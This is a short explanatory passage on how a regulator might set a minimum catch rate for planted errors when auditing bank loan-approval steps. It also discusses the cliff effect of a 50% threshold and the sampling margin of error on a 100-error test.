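Once the auditor has a catch rate, the regulator has to decide how low it can be before the declared level no longer applies. It might count an approval step only if officers catch at least half of the planted errors, and otherwise record the loans at level 7. If a cap applied from level 7 upwards, scoring just below half would make all of a bank's loans subject to the cap instead of none. With 100 planted errors, a result of 50 has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so a bank that scored 48 would have good reason to demand another test.
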